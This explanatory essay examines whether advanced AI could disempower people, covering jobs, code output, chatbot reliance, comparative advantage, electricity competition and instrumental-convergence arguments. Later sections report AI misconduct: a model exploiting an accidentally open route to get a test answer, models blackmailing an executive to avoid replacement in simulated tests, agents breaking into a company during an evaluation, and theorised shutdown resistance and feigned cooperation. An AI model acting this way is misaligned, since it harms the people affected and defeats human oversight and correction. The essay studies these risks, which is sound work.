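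*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a September 2026 working paper by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the payroll data, because young people who can't get one kind of job may take another. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones, leaving total employment at ages 22 to 25 only about 2% lower.

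The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. But the payroll data also show a gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI in occupations with few graduates, so AI could be affecting both groups.

Some employers expect AI to reduce their hiring, especially of beginners. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. Among firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling, 28.5% expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, 4.5% expected an increase, and the rest expected no effect. Where revenue was steadily falling, 41.9% expected a reduction, perhaps because AI is an easy explanation for cuts that poor sales would have forced anyway. Managers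 were less likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers (22.6% in the first group of firms), but on average they expected less hiring at both levels.

In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany asked the managers whether they would use AI for extra work instead of hiring a beginner. Some read about standard, clearly structured tasks, and others about tasks that needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The case was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that employers care more about the type of work than about the worker's age.

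### More code, little more software

AI has clearly increased how much code programmers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

The gains shrink between writing code and releasing a product. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people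 need longer to find them. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code before it goes into a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step. A value well below 1 means that more of one can't easily make up for less of the other.

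A simplified example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows what such an estimate implies. Suppose that software needs code, C, and human review, R, and that both count equally:

output = (½·C^(−3) + ½·R^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. If C and R both start at 1, doubling the code without any more review raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. In a competitive market, the reviewers' share of income would rise from half to 89% after the doubling, because review would be the scarce input. AI could do all the coding and still earn only the remaining 11%.

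At this stage, AI's share of the work can grow a lot while machines still earn only a small share of income. The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how close people are to economic irrelevance. That would change if AI could also review the code, because people would no longer supply the scarce input.

### Whether AI can take over research

AI companies report gains in more demanding work, including AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on its models does not mention this contribution. The time saved also doesn't show that the model can replace researchers, who may still choose the question and judge the answer.

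Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. The central questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

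The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the scientists rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the failures.

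A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. The results for the models they tried resemble those in software, in that the agents could do the technical work but their judgement limited what they could achieve.

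### Handing decisions to chatbots

People can also give up control in their private lives, where payroll and output figures would not show it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can get where they want just as well with a satellite receiver.

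The researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe kind, the potential to badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of them. The potential for harm was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me", later regretted it.

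Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to win approval may unintentionally encourage such cases, although some people may want to be told what to do. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

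This form of disempowerment differs from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a rich and powerful person can follow a chatbot's bad advice, and someone with no economic role can see the world clearly. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those who work with AI win because they are faster, but let it make judgements they would not have made themselves, more of the economy's work will reflect values that nobody really holds.

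### Why full automation remains untested

The argument is about what would happen if AI could do every kind of paid work. AI can't do that now, so current data on wages, jobs and spending may show how close it is, or how readily employers replace people, but not what would happen if it could.

Several of the findings depend on automation being incomplete. Young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI have mostly found others, but they might not if AI could do those jobs too. Code reviewers become more valuable because there is no cheaper way to review code. The estimate of 0.25 describes AI combined with human effort, so it can't predict what happens when AI replaces that effort.

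Falling employment among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI would be a more informative warning than falling pay, because their judgement is what AI has replaced least so far. Another would be the number of software releases starting to grow as fast as the amount of code written, since this would suggest that people were no longer holding production back.

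## Whether trade protects people when land and energy are scarce

Even if AI could do every job better than people, its owners might still gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with the theory of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if it is worse at making everything. Since almost everyone has a comparative advantage in something, some economists conclude that people will always find work. They may be right, but the work might not pay for the land and energy a person needs to live.

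### Chips and poems

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 poems, and a person can make 1 chip or 10 poems. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for each poem it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in poems, and the AI has one in chips.

Suppose the person spends an hour on poems instead of chips, and the AI moves six minutes from poems to chips. The person makes 10 more poems and 1 fewer chip, while the AI makes 10 fewer poems and 10 more chips, so together they have as many poems as before and 9 more chips. If the person sells the 10 poems to the AI's owner for p chips each, the person gains 10p − 1 chips and the owner gains 10 − 10p. Both are better off at any price between a tenth of a chip and one chip per poem.

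The owner won't pay more than one chip for a poem, because the AI could write one for that much. So the person can earn at most 10 chips an hour, which is ten times what she could make alone. But if her upkeep costs 12 chips for each hour she works, she can't live on what she earns.

Her income depends on how good the AI is at her job compared with everything else it could do, so better AI doesn't necessarily help her. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both goods, it still gives up one chip to make a poem, so she still earns at most 10 chips an hour. If it becomes ten times faster at chips alone, a poem is worth up to 10 chips and she can earn up to 100. If it becomes ten times faster at poems alone, a poem is worth only a tenth of a chip, and she earns 1 chip an hour whichever good she makes.

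### A partner that makes everything

Some optimists expect scarcity to make AI specialise. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that there is too little computing capacity for machines to do everything, so they will take over routine tasks and leave people the work that needs judgement, physical presence and improvisation.

Restrepo thinks this misreads the theory. In Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a very large country can make both goods, and its own costs then set the price at which the goods trade. An economy full of AI would be like that large country. If poems were what he calls bottleneck work, their price would rise until it was profitable to have AIs write poems as well as make chips.

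So comparative advantage doesn't reserve an occupation for people, though a person trading with a much larger partner can get all the gains from the trade. When AIs also write poems, a poem sells for what it costs an AI to write, which is one chip. The person then receives the full 10 chips, but she is still 2 chips short.

### What the theory assumes

Ricardo's result holds under several conditions, and AI could break each of them:

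- The number of producers on each side is fixed. Portugal can't respond to high wine prices by copying its winegrowers, but a company can copy an AI for as long as it can get the chips and electricity.
- Each side owns its land and its labour, and can refuse to trade.
- The stronger side can't do better by taking the weaker side's land and using it for something else.
- Trading costs little. The AI in the example needs 36 seconds to write a poem, so if checking a human poem takes it longer than that, the poem isn't worth buying at any price.

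The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* focuses on ownership. When economists say that both countries gain from trade, they mean that each ends up with more than it would have alone. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Either country can go back to making both goods itself if the other offers a bad deal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at, so the theory would correctly predict which one made the wine. It would not predict who received the wine, because the dictator could keep everything the Portuguese produced.

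The essay also points out that Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans, and perhaps richer still by taking their land. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would not spare people even a little sunlight relies on the same point. Trade can protect the weaker side only while something else, such as law or the losses expected from fighting, makes taking its land unattractive.

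### What happened to horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers to what had recently happened to horses. Horses were indispensable in farming, transport and war as late as 1910, but fifty years later they were obsolete in all three. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960, about 3 million were left.

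The table combines population figures from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007) with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
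| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

Before that, new technology had mostly been good for horse employment. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on Leontief's comparison, gives examples from England. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, and cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways ruined the long-distance coach business, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone in 1900 who expected horses to adapt to the next machine too could have cited centuries of evidence, much as people now do about workers.

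The essay applies comparative advantage to a farm. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can carry an extra 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage brings in less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

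However, tractors didn't push up the price of feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, because tractors run on fuel and each horse they replaced left more hay for the others. The other things a horse needs, such as shelter, a vet and the farmer's time, probably remained expensive. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than around 1920. So horses are a good example of machines replacing living things, but not of machines outbidding them for resources.

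The comparison also leaves out other differences between horses and people. Horses owned nothing, including their own labour, so they could not invest in the machines that replaced them. Nor could they vote, strike or sue. A farmer who got rid of a horse saved the cost of feeding it, and owners decided how many foals to breed, whereas employers don't decide how many people there are. The history of horses shows that demand for one kind of labour can collapse after centuries of growth, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to people, who have savings and legal rights.

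In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) uses some of these differences to defend his earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He argues that engines could replace horses perfectly, whereas AI can't replace people perfectly. But for a long time engines couldn't do everything a horse did either, and AI could keep improving as they did. Early tractors could plough but were no use among growing crops. A model that could do both came out in 1924. Even in 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had only tractors.

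Tabarrok also points out that people can use new technology and equipment, and horses can't. This is a real advantage, but only while it pays to invest in equipment for people. In a comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author gives a formula for an economy like one of Trammell's, in which robots work alone in one part and people work with equipment in the other:

output = A_h·L^α·K_h^(1−α) + A_r·K_r

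L is human labour, K_h is the equipment people use and K_r is the stock of robots. A_h and A_r measure how good the technology is in each part of the economy. Investors divide their money so that a dollar earns the same return in either part. The wage is then proportional to

A_h^(1/α) / A_r^((1−α)/α)

With α at its traditional value of about two-thirds, wages fall if the robots' technology improves more than three times as fast as the technology people work with. If the robots' technology improves by 10% a year and people's by 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

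Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that other people make. Horses had nothing comparable. How much owning the AIs would protect people depends on how widely they share the ownership.

The number of horses in America has recovered since the 1950s, as people have kept them for companionship and sport. Kilby cites an industry survey that counted 9.2 million in 2003. Other surveys found far fewer, partly because they missed many horses kept for pleasure. These horses depend on what their owners are willing to spend on them.

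### Machines that eat

Ricardo worried about a case that is closer to AI than the tractor is. In the chapter on machinery that he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he imagines a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that the farm would produce more if the food of fifty of them went to horses instead. The farmer makes the change because it pays. Unless the farm produces enough extra to employ the men as well as the horses, some of the men lose their living. So Ricardo, who developed the theory of comparative advantage, did not think that it guaranteed a place for every worker.

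Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) gives an example in which horses replace farm workers. Twenty men on a farm produce enough to support 26 people, themselves and six others who serve the farmer. The farmer then replaces ten of the men with five horses, which do the same work and eat as much as eight men. The farm produces as much as before, but the horses consume eight of the 26 shares, leaving 18 for people. Ten people work the farm and eight serve the farmer, who has gained two servants. The other eight people have nothing to live on.

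Senior believed this was happening in Ireland at the time and causing much of the distress there. Fifty families on 500 acres might grow barely more than they ate. If the landlord merged their plots into one farm with ten families and ten horses, it might feed only thirty families, but more would be left over to pay him rent. Senior expected such changes to bring benefits after a short interval, as better farming methods raised production. He gave no figures for how long the interval lasted.

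Senior thought that only working animals could harm workers in this way, because a loom takes over a weaver's job without consuming the food he needs. AI takes jobs and also uses electricity and land, so in this respect it resembles a working horse more than a loom.

### Bidding for energy and land

A market where AI owners and households both buy electricity works in much the same way. Suppose an AI from the first example uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour, electricity is its only cost, and companies can run as many copies as they have power for. An hour of AI work is worth 100 chips, so companies will pay up to 10 chips per kWh. If the supply of electricity is limited, they bid the price up to that level. A person whose upkeep takes 1.2 kWh for each hour she works must then pay 12 chips for that electricity, but she earns only 10 chips an hour.

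Faster AI doesn't raise her pay above the cost of her upkeep. If the AI becomes ten times faster only at making chips, her pay rises to 100 chips, but the price of electricity also rises tenfold, so her upkeep costs 120. Her hour of work still saves six minutes of AI time, or 1 kWh, and she needs 1.2 kWh. If the AI also becomes ten times faster at writing poems, her upkeep still costs 120 chips, but a poem is worth only one chip again, so she earns 10. Her hour then saves just 0.1 kWh. When one scarce input limits all production, people can live on their wages only if their work saves more of that input than they consume.

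The example is extreme, because real economies have many inputs and can produce more of most of them. But it shows why high output doesn't guarantee cheap necessities. Barnett's model has the same feature in the long run, with fixed land in place of electricity.

AI companies can often afford to pay much more for electricity than households can. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses somewhat over a kilowatt, or about 10,000 kWh a year, which is roughly what an average American household uses. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, electricity is about 6% of the rent. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the chip's owner would still make money by leaving it on, while the household would face a bill of about $10,000 a year. The owner might not buy more chips at that price, which is one reason to expect such a spike to end.

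Kulveit and colleagues describe another way people could lose access to necessities. Many goods depend on infrastructure that is profitable only when enough customers share it. If people make up a small and shrinking part of the market, firms may stop maintaining supply chains that serve only them. Prices would rise first, and then some goods would become almost impossible to buy, much as a village can lose its only bus route even though a few passengers still want it.

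Rising prices for necessities could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. In the earlier example, people's income doubles from 60 units to 120 while their share of output falls to 12%. If the land, food and energy they need originally cost 20 units in total, that cost would have to rise more than sixfold before people as a group could no longer afford them. Households that spent half their income on these necessities before it doubled would reach that point after a fourfold rise.

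Ordinary statistics might not show the change. An economy-wide price index weights each good by how much buyers spend on it. If people do only 12% of the spending, a steep rise in the price of bread would hardly affect the index. A better measure would be how many hours someone must work to afford a basic basket of food, housing and energy.

### How much electricity data centres use

Competition between AI and households is easiest to measure in electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. In 2025 they used about 485 TWh, 17% more. The IEA projected about 945 TWh for 2030, just under 3% of world use. These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and process bank payments.

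At 3%, data centres would not be outbidding the world's people for power. The IEA expected them to cause no more than about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030. But electricity is hard to transport over long distances, and data centres cluster. The United States accounted for about 45% of the electricity they used in 2024, and the IEA expected data centres to cause nearly half of the growth in American demand by 2030.

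The clearest effect on prices is in the grid run by PJM, which serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand is highest. In the auction for 2025 and 2026, the price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres, including some not yet built. The data centres' share comes to about $140 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

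But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. A grid has large fixed costs, and when it sells more power, each customer pays a smaller share of them. New data centres can therefore lower household bills where the grid has spare capacity, though they can raise bills where it doesn't. The study mostly covers years before the steepest growth in demand from AI, so its findings may not hold for the rest of the decade.

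### Whether AI would also increase supply

Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would reduce competition for both. AI could design better solar panels and reactors, and robots could build them. People could also farm with less land if AI improved crops or made it cheap to grow food indoors.

Tractors are an encouraging precedent. A farm horse ate what grew on about three acres of cropland a year. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915, and only 5 million in 1960. Most of the 80 million acres of pasture they had grazed became available for cattle. Pulling power on farms more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland hardly changed. Tractors took over nearly all the work of horses and mules and also left much more land for producing food, because they ran on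 fuel that people didn't eat.

Farms stopped adding tractors once they had enough, but there may be no such limit for AI. If the supply of electricity doubles in the earlier example, companies run twice as many AIs, and as long as the additional ones still earn 100 chips an hour, the price of a kWh stays the same. Electricity gets cheaper for people only if supply grows faster than profitable uses for AI. Senior's contemporaries expected something similar with food, where population growth would use up any increase.

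But the price of electricity can't stay far above the cost of producing it while there is somewhere to put another solar farm, because someone can profit by building one. In the long run, the question is therefore mainly about land. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year, so generating 945 TWh a year would take about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica. The world has more than a thousand times as much cropland, and solar farms can also go in deserts and on roofs.

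That leaves a lot of room, but exponential growth could use it up within a lifetime. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity demand will almost double from 2025 to 2030. After ten more doublings, which would take about half a century at that pace, data centres would need solar farms covering an area about two-thirds the size of all cropland. Growth could slow long before then, or chips could become so efficient that demand levelled off. Growth could also speed up if AI did the building.

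Over the next few years, slow grid construction is a bigger problem for households than scarce land. According to the IEA, a company can have a data centre running within two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country often takes four to eight. Until new lines are built, a region's electricity supply is close to fixed, and households compete for it directly with data centres.

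## Why a powerful AI might take resources people need

A company that outbids households for electricity uses it to serve its customers. If the instrumental convergence claim is right, a powerful enough AI would also seek electricity, land and materials for its own goals. People could then lose resources to it even if no firms or states were competing.

### From a chess robot to land and energy

An early version of the argument comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines a robot that cares only about playing chess. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

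1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it tries to prevent that.
3. If someone gives it a different goal, it will also play less chess, so it protects its goal.
4. With more space, time, energy and matter it could do better at chess, so it tries to get them.
5. Nothing in its goal tells it to care who loses those resources.

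Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and expects them in advanced AI of any design unless its makers explicitly counteract them.

The first step assumes that the robot consistently pursues a goal, which many machines don't. Omohundro argues that competition and self-improvement would push AI systems towards consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles while others charged for each trip. An AI that examined its own design would have reason to remove weaknesses like this.

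Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure about this point, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. But he reaches a similar conclusion about resources by combining two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The means he lists are surviving, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

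Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might keep seeking more resources, whereas people often stop once they are comfortable. With advanced technology, it could turn matter and energy into computers, backup copies or defences, which are useful for almost any goal. Even an AI whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the resources of other stars to plan better and protect itself. If it could build a spacecraft that copied itself, a single launch would give it access to a large part of the universe.

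Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an AI uses. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could count them again to be more certain, then build better instruments and count again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside for the AI, it would never have a reason to stop.

An AI with a modest goal has much less reason to keep checking its work if each check has even a small downside. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted, and each check halves that chance. If each check sets the AI back by even a millionth of what success is worth to it, it stops after 13 checks. So such an AI seeks unlimited resources only if getting and using them has almost no downside for it.

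The argument for taking people's resources therefore needs several conditions:

- The AI consistently pursues a goal, and more resources would keep helping it.
- Taking the resources costs the AI less than they are worth to it, allowing for resistance and for other things it could do instead.
- The AI has no other goal, such as people's welfare, that outweighs the gain.

Bostrom acknowledges that the second condition can fail. An AI with no easy way to get more resources may do better using what it has, and rivals may already have taken the resources within its reach. His boldest conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. He says nobody yet fully understands how several superintelligences would treat one another.

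### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They ask which actions would be best for most goals, rather than assuming a particular goal.

A simple example is an agent that can enter one of two rooms but can't come back out. The small room has one place to stand and the large room has three, and the agent will stay forever in whichever place it chooses. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four places. The highest reward is in the large room in 18 of them and in the small room in the other six, so an agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run usually does best to enter the large room.

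If being switched off leaves an AI with fewer options, most goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with "game over", while one who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. They prove that the same pattern holds whenever the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. "Most" here means that if we take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of reshuffling them among the states, the action with more options is best in at least as many cases as the other.

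They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

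If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two places to stay forever has a power of 2/3. With n places, its power is n/(n + 1), so going from 1,000 places to 2,000 raises power only from 0.9990 to 0.9995. The theorem concerns which option is better for more goals, and gives little indication of how much an agent would sacrifice to get it.

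The theorem also doesn't cover taking resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Their results apply to agents that always act optimally in a finite world, and real systems rarely act optimally. In a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extends the theory to learned behaviour.

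### Where the critics disagree

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random. He finds that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its desires unchanged, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, technology or resources.

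Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and might fail. An AI that only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to stop and gather resources. Defenders of convergence might reply that getting resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires.

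The milk example works because the goal is small and urgent. A company is more likely to give an expensive AI a long task, such as curing a disease or raising profits, where gathering resources first can help. But this argument depends on what companies will ask for and how they will train AI, and no longer on random desires.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would seek power, and the much stronger claim that it would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

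He makes three objections to the theorem. One is that it is mainly about avoiding being switched off. This would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try.

Another objection is a thought experiment in which the switched-off state is replaced by Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so engineers could make AI safe by adding it. If that wouldn't work because a sensible agent would see little difference between all those states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which also undermines the argument about being switched off.

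Thorstad's remaining objection is that real agents don't get their values by reshuffling. He considers a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who most values helping her. Reshuffling his values gives 24 results, 18 of which favour a crime, just as 18 of 24 favour the large room. But his upbringing and capacity to learn shaped his values, so nobody would conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal.

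These objections seriously weaken the claim that mathematics alone makes dangerous AI likely. They don't refute the conditional argument that an AI has a reason to take what people need if it pursues an open-ended goal, can take resources easily and doesn't care about people. How likely anyone is to build such a system depends on how training works.

### Unrequested means in AI systems

Thorstad thinks language models give some grounds for optimism about training. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o's answer was no, because that would cause unnecessary harm. He contrasts GPT-4o with simpler systems that learned the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys when it should have used them to open chests.

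The answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan, but a model can describe good behaviour in conversation and act differently when trying to finish a task. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* discusses a 2024 case in which OpenAI asked its model o1-preview to break into a computer program as a security exercise, but the program failed to start. The model found that the testers had accidentally left open a way to control the machine that ran the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the answer.

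Yudkowsky's explanation is that companies train models to solve hard problems, which rewards noticing mistakes, backing up and trying another way. A model that gave up easily would be less profitable, so companies would replace it. This is a reason to expect persistence whether or not models' goals are random. But a persistent system can still have a limited goal, and the model in this case used its extra access only to finish the exercise.

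An AI can also try to survive because doing so helps it achieve another goal. In June 2025, Anthropic reported simulated tests in which models from several developers handled email for a fictional company. Some models blackmailed an executive to stop him from replacing them, though nobody had asked them to protect themselves. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the tests show what models can do under pressure but are a poor guide to how often they would do it.

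In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The research organisation METR concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. If METR is right, the agents sought access for the sake of a test, as o1-preview did, and were not building up resources for later use. A system with a longer task would have more reason to build up resources.

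### Taking resources and leaving people some

Instrumental convergence gives a single agent a reason to take resources. The argument from usefulness is that in a competitive system, there is one less reason to leave people any resources once they are no longer needed. Neither argument implies the other. An AI without rivals might take farmland from productive workers because the land was worth more to it than their work. Obedient AI systems with no aims beyond their assigned tasks could still make people economically irrelevant, because firms that used them would outcompete firms that didn't.

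*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, argues that advanced AI will probably convert most of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. If many AIs compete, those with more machines have an advantage, so each has a strong incentive to build them quickly. If they act together as one agent, they might hesitate before doing something so hard to undo, but according to the essay they would probably still go ahead. The date is a guess, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on what each AI ultimately wants.

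Whether an AI leaves people enough to live on depends partly on whether it needs them and partly on whether it cares about them.

| | The AI cares about people | The AI doesn't care about people |
|---|---|---|
| **It needs people** | It has two separate reasons to leave them resources. | It has a reason for as long as it needs them. |
| **It doesn't need people** | It has a reason for as long as it cares. | Only the cost of taking their resources protects them. |

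People are safest when an AI both needs them and cares about them, because if they lose one protection, they still have the other. Many people would say good employers treat their staff well for both reasons.

An AI that doesn't care about people may need them to run power plants and chip factories. If those workers stopped, it would soon run out of electricity, and it couldn't replace its chips as they wore out. It would have a strong reason to keep them alive and working, though it might do so by threatening them rather than paying them well. It would also need the people who grow their food, maintain their equipment and train their successors. But it would have no such reason to keep other people alive, such as retired teachers.

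This protection lasts only until machines can mine the metals, make the chips, run the power plants and repair one another. An AI that planned ahead would try to reach that point sooner, because until then people could stop it by refusing to work. In the meantime, it might behave much like an AI that cared about them. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose goal is to calculate pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected destroying them to produce more. A long record of good behaviour while AI depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

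If an AI cared about people but no longer needed them, they could live very well without working, but their lives would depend on exactly what it cared about. An AI that wanted people to be comfortable might give them food and houses but no say in anything, while one that wanted them to run their own lives would have to leave them land and power too.

### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay is about AI that neither needs people nor cares about them. He is replying to optimists who say that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth's resources. Suppose they built enough solar collectors to surround the Sun and catch all its light. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap. The share of sunlight that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

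πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people would have no reason to give up even a very small share of its resources to keep them alive.

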